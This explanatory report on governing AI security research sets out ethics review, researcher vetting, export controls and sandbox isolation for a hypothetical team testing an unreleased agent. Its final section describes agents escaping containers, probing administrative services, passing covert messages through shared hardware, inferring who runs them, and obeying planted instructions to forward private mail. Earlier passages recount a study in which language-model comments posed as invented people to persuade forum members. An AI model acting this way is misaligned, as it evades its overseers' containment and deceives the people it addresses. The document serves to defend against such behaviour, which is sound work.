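In August 2020, a professor and two postgraduate students at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code changes (patches) to the developers of Linux, a free operating system that anyone may help to improve. They wanted to see whether the maintainers who check contributions would notice the errors. The team used false identities, according to a timeline by the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board quoted in Machek (2021). Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports a total of five patches from two invented accounts. In an open letter quoted in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers counted three incorrect patches.

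The direct technical damage was small. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the advisory board found none of the deliberately flawed code in the main version of Linux. The researchers maintained that they had harmed no users and had fixed three real bugs, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. They conceded that they had wasted the maintainers' time.

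The maintainers lost much more time in April 2021, when the same group sent new patches for a different project. They no longer trusted the group, so they banned the whole university from contributing and began to re-examine its earlier work, including 190 patches that had nothing to do with the experiment. The advisory board soon concluded that the group had sent the new patches in good faith. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping with the checks.

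No ethics board had seen the plan. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that Kangjie Lu, the professor in charge, went to the university's board only after the controversy became public, and that the board confirmed it did not consider such projects its responsibility. The board would probably have exempted the project if he had asked beforehand. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the heads of the department learned the details on 21 April, eight months after the first patches.

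People still disagree about who should have stopped the experiment. Michael Oakes, a university official who had led review boards for 20 years, told Times Higher Education that sending computer-science experiments to such boards would be misguided and that departments should supervise this work themselves. The Linux Foundation wanted the boards involved. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* lists among the foundation's conditions that future reviews of experiments on people should normally ensure their consent. Oakes agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission.

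The usual defence of such a design is that a warning would have spoiled it. American rules let a board waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights, the research would be impracticable otherwise, and the subjects learn about it afterwards where appropriate. The Minnesota team could have asked a few leaders of the Linux project for permission, without telling the other maintainers, and let those leaders block the flawed patches. Companies do much the same when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. A board would still have had to approve deceiving the individual maintainers, but someone in the project would have agreed to the test.

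The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They had not asked the maintainers for consent before experimenting on them, but they did ask before revealing the three patches, because the emails would show who had replied.

### Zurich: advice the researchers could ignore

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had experimented on the forum for months. The researchers had posted more than a thousand comments written by language models and counted how often members said a comment had changed their mind. The models posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the member's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. They did not tell the members about the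 experiment, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan for this study in advance and noticed the main problems. The university told the press that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its opinion was a recommendation, and the researchers went ahead without following its advice on disclosure and the rules. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

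In a draft of the results, the researchers claimed that the models had been several times as persuasive as human commenters. After the protests, they agreed not to publish. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee announced stricter reviews, including contact with online communities before any such experiment.

For the host of a sandbox, the Zurich case is more worrying than the Minnesota one. Consulting someone would close the gap at Minnesota, but at Zurich the right people gave largely the right advice and it changed too little. A reviewer's conditions need to be tied to something the researchers want.

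### Stanford: no review, no money

Stanford University uses grants for this purpose. Its Ethics and Society Review has examined proposals to a large AI funding programme since 2020, and the programme does not release the money until the review is complete. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, describe the steps:

1. The researchers add a statement to their grant application, usually about a page long. It names the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design decisions that will reduce them.
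2. The funding programme picks the proposals it would like to support on scientific merit.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each of these and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The researchers either pass or have to respond to the comments, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends a recommendation to the programme, which makes the final decision.

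The panel began to require the second half of the statement, a specific countermeasure, because early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. In one project on sensing stress at work, the researchers at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of comments, they committed to explaining the privacy protections in every paper from the project.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. Researchers had to respond to the panel on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and the panel eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Deliberate misuse came up often and later became more prominent. By November 2024 the review had handled more than 160 proposals, and Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, counted a risk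 of deliberate misuse in 61% of its projects.

The review's effect on the research is less certain. In a survey, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. But only 23 of the 35 small projects answered, and if the review influenced none of the other twelve, the share falls to about 38%. In interviews with people from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and they note that some applicants chose this programme because it had an ethics review. The results show that researchers tolerate the process and that it finds overlooked risks, but not that it prevented any harm.

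The method can work beyond a single university. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that every proposal in line for funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme went through an ethics procedure, with at least two independent experts carrying out the screening. But a funder can't impose this on a project that needs no grant, and the hypothetical team might get everything it needs from the company. A sandbox host can refuse to open the accounts regardless of who funds the team.

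### Conferences judge the finished work

Conferences can review the ethics of research that has avoided every earlier review. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021 and that year accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, the organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, has required authors since 2025 to discuss the ethics of their work in each submission.

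| Reviewer | When it acts | What it examines | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| American university board | Before data collection | Risks to human subjects | Permission to start |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid out | Risks to society | The grant, if the funder agrees |
| Conference | After the work is done | The submitted paper | Publication |

The Minnesota case shows the limits of intervening at the publication stage. In late 2020, four outside researchers complained to the organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the team had submitted its paper. By then the maintainers had been dealing with the patches since August. Rejecting a paper denies researchers a publication but doesn't give anybody their time back, and it has no effect on a company that never meant to publish.

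The rules may still help if researchers consider the conference's questions when they design a study. There is little evidence for this. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* notes that previous studies covered single rounds of review or ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether ethics reviews change the research itself.

### Is review too slow and inexpert?

Researchers often complain that ethics committees are too slow and do not understand computers. The second complaint is largely true of university boards. *The Menlo Report* concedes that they have limited expertise in computing and may wrongly exempt a risky study or give it a shortened review. A board that has never seen an agent use tools is likely to ask a research team about consent forms but not whether the agent is connected to a real mail server.

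Reviewers also need expertise outside computing. The Minnesota researchers were specialists in software security, but they overlooked the people who received their emails. The host's assessment panel already includes a specialist in attacks on AI and someone from an organisation that an attack could hurt. If the panel adds someone with experience of human-subjects research, it can also do the ethical review. Stanford HAI likewise recommends bringing in extra reviewers for particular projects instead of building a separate process.

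Delay hurts a team that has only twelve weeks. At Stanford, 25 of the 35 small projects passed without having to reply to the panel, and the researchers interviewed were content with a statement of about a page. Nearly all of them said a heavier process would have put them off, so a host that asks for thirty pages will get either fewer applicants or worse answers. The invented team could write its statement in an afternoon, and the panel could read it alongside the national-security assessment, before the twelve weeks begin. An early review also saves work. One Stanford researcher had already collected the data and so could not act on the panel's advice about collecting it.

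*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) makes the more serious criticism that some researchers have come to treat approval as a box to tick before the real work starts. It proposes a second review after the research to complement the first. For the invented project, this would take perhaps a day, and the panel would learn which of its predictions had been wrong.

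### Conditions the reviewers could impose

The invented project should pass with conditions. The host opens no accounts until the team has signed those conditions.

- **Contact with outsiders:** The team sends no message, page or patch to anyone outside the mock office. If it later wants to test real users, it makes a new application and goes to the university's board.
- **Personal data:** The team replaces names and contact details in the copied pages before the first run, and a member of the host's staff checks a sample. The team deletes any remaining personal data at the end of an agreed period.
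- **Interests:** The funder, the company and each researcher declare what they stand to gain or lose. No payment depends on how well the agent performs.
- **Readers:** The precautions for people who read harmful output are in place before the first log is opened, and the host pays for them.
- **People to warn:** The team draws up a list of whom to contact if the agent reaches an outsider, including the network providers who could reach people the team cannot identify.
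- **Changes:** A new kind of deception, a new source of real data or a new group of affected people goes back to the panel before the team acts on it.
- **Review afterwards:** Within a month of the last run, the team and the panel compare the harms they expected with what happened, and the host gives the next applicants a summary.

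## Deciding who is admitted

The reviewers have approved the invented project, but nobody can log in yet. The host still has to decide separately whether to admit each of the four researchers and how much access to give them, because one may need much less access than another, or may have an outside job that disqualifies them.

### An admission procedure in eight steps

The proposed procedure below borrows from existing schemes. It starts with the least demanding checks, so that applicants who fail early have not handed over private information unnecessarily. Every applicant supplies the evidence in the middle column. The last column applies only to applicants who want reduced safeguards, an unreleased model or access to a model's internals.

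| Step | Evidence from every applicant | Extra evidence for deeper access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Passport or identity card, shown in person or by video | Citizenship and permanent residence, if an export rule depends on them |
| 2. Answerable institution | Letter from an official who can sign for the university | A security contact whom the host can reach at night |
| 3. Competence | Short practical test in a dummy sandbox | Experience with agents, or a supervised first week |
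| 4. Need | A paragraph on what the person will do | Reasons why the next lower level of access would not be enough |
| 5. Conflicts of interest | Declaration of jobs, funding and shares | Confirmation from employers, and comments from the model owner |
| 6. Security training | Half-day course with a test | Drill in stopping a run and reporting a stolen login |
| 7. Signed terms | Rules of use, signed by the researcher and the university | A list of what is confidential, and a right to publish the rest |
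| 8. Expiry and withdrawal | An account that closes on the project's last day | Renewal every four weeks, with another look at need |

A passport proves an applicant's identity but doesn't show how they will behave. Publications are limited evidence of competence because they show that an applicant can design an attack, but not that they can run one safely. In the practical test, the applicant supervises a harmless agent that at some point tries to open a forbidden address. To pass, the applicant must notice the attempt, stop the run and report it. A well-known professor may fail this test, and a doctoral student can pass it without having published any papers.

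An applicant's institution matters because it will still exist after the researcher has moved on. A university can discipline its staff, pay for damage and respond to legal claims years later. Independent researchers have no such backing, but a host that required a university post would lose some very good testers. A university or charity could instead agree to take responsibility for independent researchers.

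Step 4 does the most to limit the harm one person can do. Hurel and colleagues advise restricting access to what the task requires, which the host can do only if it knows each person's task. Someone who builds the mock office, for example, does not need to read the unreleased agent's answers.

Whoever is on duty at the host can suspend an account immediately. Only the host's management can withdraw access permanently, and it has to give written reasons, which the researcher can appeal against. Duty staff will suspend an account more readily if they know that doing so won't end someone's project.

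### Vetted researchers under European law

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest of these services. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes both. Researchers who want public data, such as posts that anyone can read, apply directly to the company. Researchers who want data that only the company holds apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the company to provide the data.

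According to the European Commission, applicants for non-public data must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results. They can request only data they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). This brings ChatGPT under Article 40, which gives researchers data but not permission to attack a model. The invented team could not use the article to get a version of the agent with fewer refusals, and the agent is not on the list anyway because it is unreleased.

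The procedure for non-public data is too new to judge. The detailed rules came into force in October 2025, and by February 2026 the German regulator had received nine applications. According to Windwehr's *Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat* (2026), applicants withdrew most of these because they could request the same data by the easier public route. Most of the large services are established in Ireland. The law firm Matheson reports in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet required any company to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application.

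Researchers have more experience with public data, though much of that experience has been bad. The Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because it found that the company had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation access before the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The same organisation had lost an earlier case because it had waited too long to sue. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a collection of researchers' correspondence with X in which no applicant had received direct access. X had rejected some outright and repeatedly sent others further questions.

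The 4.7% figure does not show how many of the rejected applicants were eligible. But a company has an obvious reason to reject people who want to study it, so the model owner should be able to comment on applicants but not decide whom to admit. The host should send an applicant all its questions at once and give its answer by a fixed date, such as ten working days later.

### Trusted-access programmes and government clearance

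AI companies have their own schemes for security specialists but are much less open about their criteria. In late 2025 OpenAI announced a trusted-access programme that would offer its latest models and extra features to partners and known customers in security. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that the company was still deciding which abilities to reserve for them. In June 2026 Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

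Such programmes select people by their role and their relationship with the company. This is a reasonable way to get a defensive tool quickly to those who need it, but a poor way to choose independent critics. It puts outsiders with good ideas at a disadvantage and favours existing customers, who could lose their relationship with the company by criticising it.

Government clearance means that the government is willing to trust a person with secrets. In the United States, an agency or contractor must sponsor the person, investigators look into matters such as criminal records, debts and foreign contacts, and normally only citizens qualify. Clearance doesn't show that the person can supervise an agent, so a cleared applicant would still have to pass the practical test.

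| | Article 40, non-public data | Trusted-access programmes | US government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National regulator | The company, sometimes with the government | A government agency |
| Who can apply | Researchers at a research organisation | Mainly partners and known customers | People with a sponsor |
| Need | Data necessary for research on systemic risks | Defensive security work | A need to know the particular secret |
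| Interests | Independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding | A business relationship helps | Debts and foreign ties count against the person |
| Nationality | No condition | US organisations only in some cases | Citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Publication | Required | Depends on the company's terms | Often subject to official review |

Article 40 is the best model for the invented project because it ties admission to independence and publication. It does not test applicants' competence, which matters less for someone who analyses data than for someone who runs an agent. None of the four researchers needs security clearance, since the project uses no classified information.

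### When showing something to a colleague is an export

Suppose the sandbox is in the United States, and the foreign member of the invented team is a doctoral student on an ordinary student visa. *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists as current, treats any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing the student a page of controlled source code would count.

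US citizens, holders of a green card and protected persons such as refugees are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For everyone else, a deemed export is not automatically illegal. It needs a licence only if the rules control that item for that country, and much ordinary commercial software needs none. The host therefore has to look at what the student would actually see:

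- **The agent's answers.** For years the bureau's position was that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.
- **Source code and technical documents from the company.** These could count as controlled technology. The company should state their export classification in writing before the student sees them.
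- **The weights.** They stay on the company's servers. A control on the weights of the most advanced models had existed on paper since January 2025, though the government did not enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in effect since 19 November 2026 removes it.

The November rule also restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It is not aimed at a student who sends text to a model from an American laboratory. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the restriction a significant exception to the bureau's earlier guidance on cloud computing, so a host should not rely on legal advice that predates the rule.

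### How a university can lose its research exemption

American universities avoid most of these problems through an exemption for open research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such technology and software from the export rules if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A sponsor may review the paper only to check that it does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A short delay to protect a patent is also allowed.

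The University of California warns its researchers that the exemption no longer applies if the sponsor can use its review to decide whether the results are published. In the hypothetical team's case, the company may therefore remove its own secret instructions from the paper but may not have a veto over publishing the failure rate.

Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the exemption if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* adds that unofficial restrictions count. If the company informally asks the university to leave the foreign student out, and the university agrees as a precaution, it may bring the whole project's results under the export rules.

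Under coordinated disclosure, the team plans to wait for a repair before it publishes. Unlike a delay for a patent or a check for the sponsor's secrets, this wait could make the results subject to export rules during the repair period. The results qualify for the exemption again once the restriction expires. They may not need a licence even if the rules apply, but the university's export office should find out before the first run, and it can ask the bureau for help if the answer is unclear.

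The exemption covers only what the research produces and not any controlled material the company supplies for the work, so the student may be free to see every result and still need a licence for one of the company's files. A finished draft is easier to handle, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) treats a manuscript as published when someone sends it to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewer intending to make it public if it is accepted.

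### The order against foreign users in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

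A researcher's finding had prompted this. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that someone at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models.

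On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), it lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June.

According to Mayer Brown, the order was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and the first time it had treated remote access as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court. The department ended the controls but didn't withdraw its claim to the power to impose them, so a host can't assume that the older, more permissive guidance will protect a foreign researcher next time.

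The controls lasted 18 days, more than a fifth of a twelve-week project, or about 430 of the invented team's 2,000 runs. The host should be able to switch off one person's account without stopping everyone else, which Anthropic could not do. The foreign student could not count on an exemption like the one the trusted partners received, because it covered employees of listed organisations and a doctoral student may not be an employee. She should also have work that does not depend on the company's agent. She can use the second model for this, since anyone can download its weights.

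### How British testers lost and regained access

Nationality can also exclude an entire institution, even a close ally's. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had done so. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

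Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official as saying that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

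The British government lobbied against the policy. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the United States. Narayan was cautious about how long it would last, saying, according to The Indian Express, that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

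The public record leaves some doubt about how strict the policy was. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the Americans had finished testing it first or they did not apply the policy to every model. The reported request was about the order of testing and did not ask the companies to exclude AISI permanently. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

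AISI's July incident was a better reason to question it than its nationality. After the incident, a careful model owner might have wanted proof of AISI's new network controls, but the American official is not reported to have mentioned this. AISI could have worked to meet a condition about network controls, but it can't change its nationality.

A government may still want to repair its own systems before it lets other countries study a model that can attack them. This is a reason for a short delay with a published end date, but a weak reason to turn away a foreign member of an American university team, who would work under the host's supervision and see only the model's answers.

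### The argument that gatekeeping suppresses research

Some critics of admission procedures want fewer barriers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research. The terms prohibit many of the tests that would reveal a flaw, and a company can close the account of anyone who runs them, or even sue. Researchers need an account to see a chatbot's answers, so a ban ends their research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

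The threat of legal action can deter researchers even if it is never carried out. Klyman and colleagues note that much of the existing research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may decide the legal risk is not worth it. If they are right, the published record is biased because it mostly contains findings by people the companies tolerate. They do not measure how much research the risk prevents, which would be hard because experiments that are never started leave no record.

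They propose that Congress create a safe harbour, a legal promise that researchers who follow strict rules of good faith will not face punishment. This would go into a bill that already contained such protection for social media research. They also propose that Congress extend the Defense Department's rewards for finding security flaws in AI models to cover unsafe behaviour by the models. They supported an exemption from copyright law, but warned that researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

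There is little public sign that Congress has adopted either remedy. The closest parallel is in Europe, where in July 2026 the European Commission accepted a commitment from the social media platform X to state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically, as Samuel reports. OpenAI's trusted-access programme gives permission in advance only to people the company selects, so it is not a safe harbour.

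Safety testing adds a risk once the model has tools and reduced safeguards. In 2026, agents broke into real companies during safety tests. Klyman and colleagues claim that testing adds no safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That part of their argument was plausible in 2024 for someone typing questions into a chatbot that was already on sale.

The argument against vetting researchers holds for products that anyone can buy. Testing such a product gives a researcher no access that a criminal could not also buy, so vetting the researcher protects nobody. A safe harbour is therefore the right rule for ordinary access, while deeper access needs an admission procedure.

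A sandbox host can offer a limited safe harbour by contract without waiting for Congress. The host promises not to sue researchers or close their ordinary accounts because of work within the approved project, whatever the results. The promise also covers honest mistakes that researchers report immediately, since people who fear punishment may hide an accident until it is too late to contain it. It does not cover anyone who copies the model or conceals an incident, and it cannot bind prosecutors or outsiders whom the agent harms.

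### What checks on insiders can achieve

Barriers against outsiders don't stop insiders, who already have valid logins. Meta had approved the researchers who received LLaMA, and the weights still leaked. Stricter vetting has limited power to prevent such leaks because dishonest applicants are rare.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends to steal something, and a background check identifies such people 80% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. These figures are invented. Among 1,000 applicants, the check flags on average 0.8 thieves and about 50 honest people, so the chance that a flagged person is a thief is

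0.8 / (0.8 + 49.95) ≈ 1.6%.

More than 98% of the people the host would turn away are honest, and one thief in five would still get in. Nationality is an even worse test because it flags every honest applicant from the country in question. The host should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask a further question, not as a reason to refuse.

An admission check also can't predict who will later turn dishonest or be threatened by a foreign intelligence service. The host gains more by limiting what any one person can take. In the invented project, nobody on the team can access the weights, the number of questions is capped, and a second person must approve each copy of the attack software. These limits work equally well whether a researcher is a thief, is being blackmailed, or is honest but has had a laptop stolen.

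### The four applications

The invented team applies a month before the first run. All four pass the identity check, and the university signs for them.

| Applicant | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Leads the project and reads logs | Admitted, with permission to read logs but not to start runs |
| Postdoctoral researcher | Writes the attack software and runs it | Admitted after a second attempt at the drill |
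| Doctoral student, a foreign national | Studies the agent's written reasoning | Admitted, but without the company's source code for now |
| Research engineer | Builds the mock office and reads logs | Refused |

The professor asks for full access because she is in charge. She does not plan to run experiments herself, so she fails step 4 for everything except the logs. She also declares that the company gave money to her group the year before. The host accepts this because the money did not depend on any result, and it adds the gift to the project's public list of interests.

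The postdoctoral researcher has published several well-known attacks, but in the drill he let the agent continue for eleven minutes after it tried to open a forbidden address because he wanted to see what it would do next. Curiosity is useful almost everywhere else in the project, and the host explains why it isn't here. The researcher repeats the drill two days later and stops the run within a minute.

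The company asks the host to exclude the doctoral student because of her nationality. The host asks which law requires this, and the company cannot name one. The university could lose its research exemption if she were excluded. She would also see only text from the agent. The host admits her and lists the files she may not open until the company has classified them. If a new government order applies to her, the host will suspend her access to the agent, and she will continue with the model that has published weights.

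The research engineer also works one day a week for a competitor that sells its own agent. He declared this, and nobody doubts his honesty, but after twelve weeks he would know how an unreleased product fails and could not forget it while working for the competitor. The host therefore refuses him under step 5 and tells him in writing.

He appeals within the five working days the terms allow. The appeal goes to the second panel, which also hears appeals about the project as a whole. He argues that he has signed secrecy agreements with both companies and that the host never considered giving him less access than he requested.

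The panel rejects his first argument because a secrecy agreement lets a company sue after a leak, but nobody would notice a leak here. A competitor that used the leaked information to avoid the same mistakes would just look competent. The panel accepts his second argument because he can build the mock office and test it with the published model without access to any of the company's secrets. It orders the host to give him an account for that work alone. A second person has to inspect what he builds before the unreleased agent runs in it.

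The panel also tells him he can ask it to reconsider the rest of its decision if he leaves the competitor before the first run and agrees not to return until the company has released the agent. He decides to keep his other job, so the 100 hours of log reading now fall on three people instead of four, or nearly three hours a week each.

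## Isolating the environment

The hypothetical team's members have accounts, but the environment they will use does not exist yet. The host facility first has to build one that contains the agent even when it obeys a harmful instruction, because the team will be trying to make it obey such instructions.

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to the risks of increasingly capable agents. On 12 November it published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The guidance focuses on higher-risk tests, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the testers have reduced its safeguards. Its precautions also suit the invented project.

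ASD asks testers to begin with a threat model, limit permissions, use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. To build the barriers, the host can draw on OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* of 23 October and on press reports about it.

### Building the layers in order

#### The threat model

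A threat model is a list of what could go wrong and by what route. ASD wants it to cover the ways an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. For the invented project it could start like this:

| Tool or connection | Possible misuse | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Contact with a live website | It opens saved pages only |
| Email | A message to a stranger | The mail server delivers only to dummy accounts |
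| Files | Damage to the facility's own data | The agent sees one folder of invented files, which the host restores after each run |
| Link to the company's model | Use of tools on the company's side | The company switches such tools off and confirms this in writing |
| Connection to the log | Changes to the record | The log accepts new entries but no changes |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Companies can run a model's web search or code execution tools on their own servers. If either tool is left on, the agent can reach the internet without going through the facility's firewall.

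An agent may also learn more about its surroundings than its host expects. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. The facility should therefore keep real names out of machine labels, folders and accounts.

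Any threat model will miss something, so the other layers also have to work against misuse that nobody listed.

#### Separate machines and networks

A container is a restricted space for a program on a shared computer. It hides other programs, files and networks, and the operator can limit how much memory and processor time the program uses. But as The Stack explains, containers on the same computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer, has its own kernel.

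OpenAI puts each container inside a small virtual machine and surrounds the physical server with a firewall, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, and if it escapes that too, the firewall limits what it can contact.

A flaw in Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside small virtual machines, shows why the second layer is worth having. It let a container user take control of the surrounding virtual machine. According to the February 2026 security notice, as summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the flaw was not known to endanger the physical server or any other container.

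Isolation layers on one computer still share its hardware. In one of OpenAI's experiments, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged messages without a network connection because both virtual machines ran on the same physical computer. The invented project is small enough to use a dedicated computer and run one agent at a time. At 33 runs per working day, a computer operating around the clock has about 43 minutes for each run.

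Administrative connections are harder to remove. OpenAI kept some to collect measurements, store logs and check logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it had already begun to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that a single compromised job cannot open a path to the internet or to internal systems.

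The facility can avoid most of these connections by installing all the software before the first run and keeping the logs and logins on the project's own network. The only remaining outside connection is to the company's model, and the firewall permits only that destination. If the firewall fails too, the agent can contact real systems. The host then depends on the agent having no useful credentials and on staff noticing the failure and stopping the run.

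The isolating software also needs regular updates, but these can come late. During its tests, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The developers had removed the cause from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release corrected versions until 21 October.

#### Least permission

Under the principle of least permission, a person or program gets only the rights that the task requires. In the mock office, the agent can send mail but can't change the mail server's settings, and the software that carries out its requests has no administrator rights. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI cut back its standing privileges, which are rights that a person or program holds even when not using them.

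After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then restored a narrower way to execute code and examined each kind of work separately. Because the facility is starting from nothing, it can begin with an agent that has no tools and add each tool only after someone has written down which research question needs it.

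This layer limits what an agent's mistakes can affect, but it can't prevent misuse of a permission the agent needs. An agent that must send email can send a threat. In the mock office, that threat goes to a dummy mailbox. If the host has granted too many permissions by mistake, the network barriers are still in place.

#### Short-lived credentials

A credential is anything that proves a right to enter, such as a password or an access token. ASD recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The facility can issue a new token at the start of each run and cancel it at the end. If an agent saves its token in a file and an agent in a later run finds it, the token will no longer work.

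The token works during the run, so expiry limits how long a stolen token can be used but does not prevent theft. If the automatic cancellation fails, a stolen token gives access only to the mock office, provided that the facility has never used the same credential anywhere else. The login to the company's model is more valuable and should be kept in the software that connects the two sites, where the agent cannot read it.

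#### Simulated services

OpenAI's models still have to learn to search and browse, so the company built what it calls an offline world, a large indexed store of saved web pages. Saved pages can be read but cannot accept an order or a login, so experiments that involve such actions need working imitations of websites. WebArena, an independent research project that Huxiu describes, provides a shop, a forum, a content-management site and a platform for joint software development that researchers can run on their own machines. It also checks the results on the sites themselves. If the task was to create a code repository, for example, WebArena checks that the repository exists rather than relying on the agent's report.

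The hypothetical team needs both kinds. The agent reads saved pages in which the team has planted instructions, and it uses an imitation mail server. If the agent obeys an instruction to forward private mail to an attacker, the message goes only to a mailbox the team controls.

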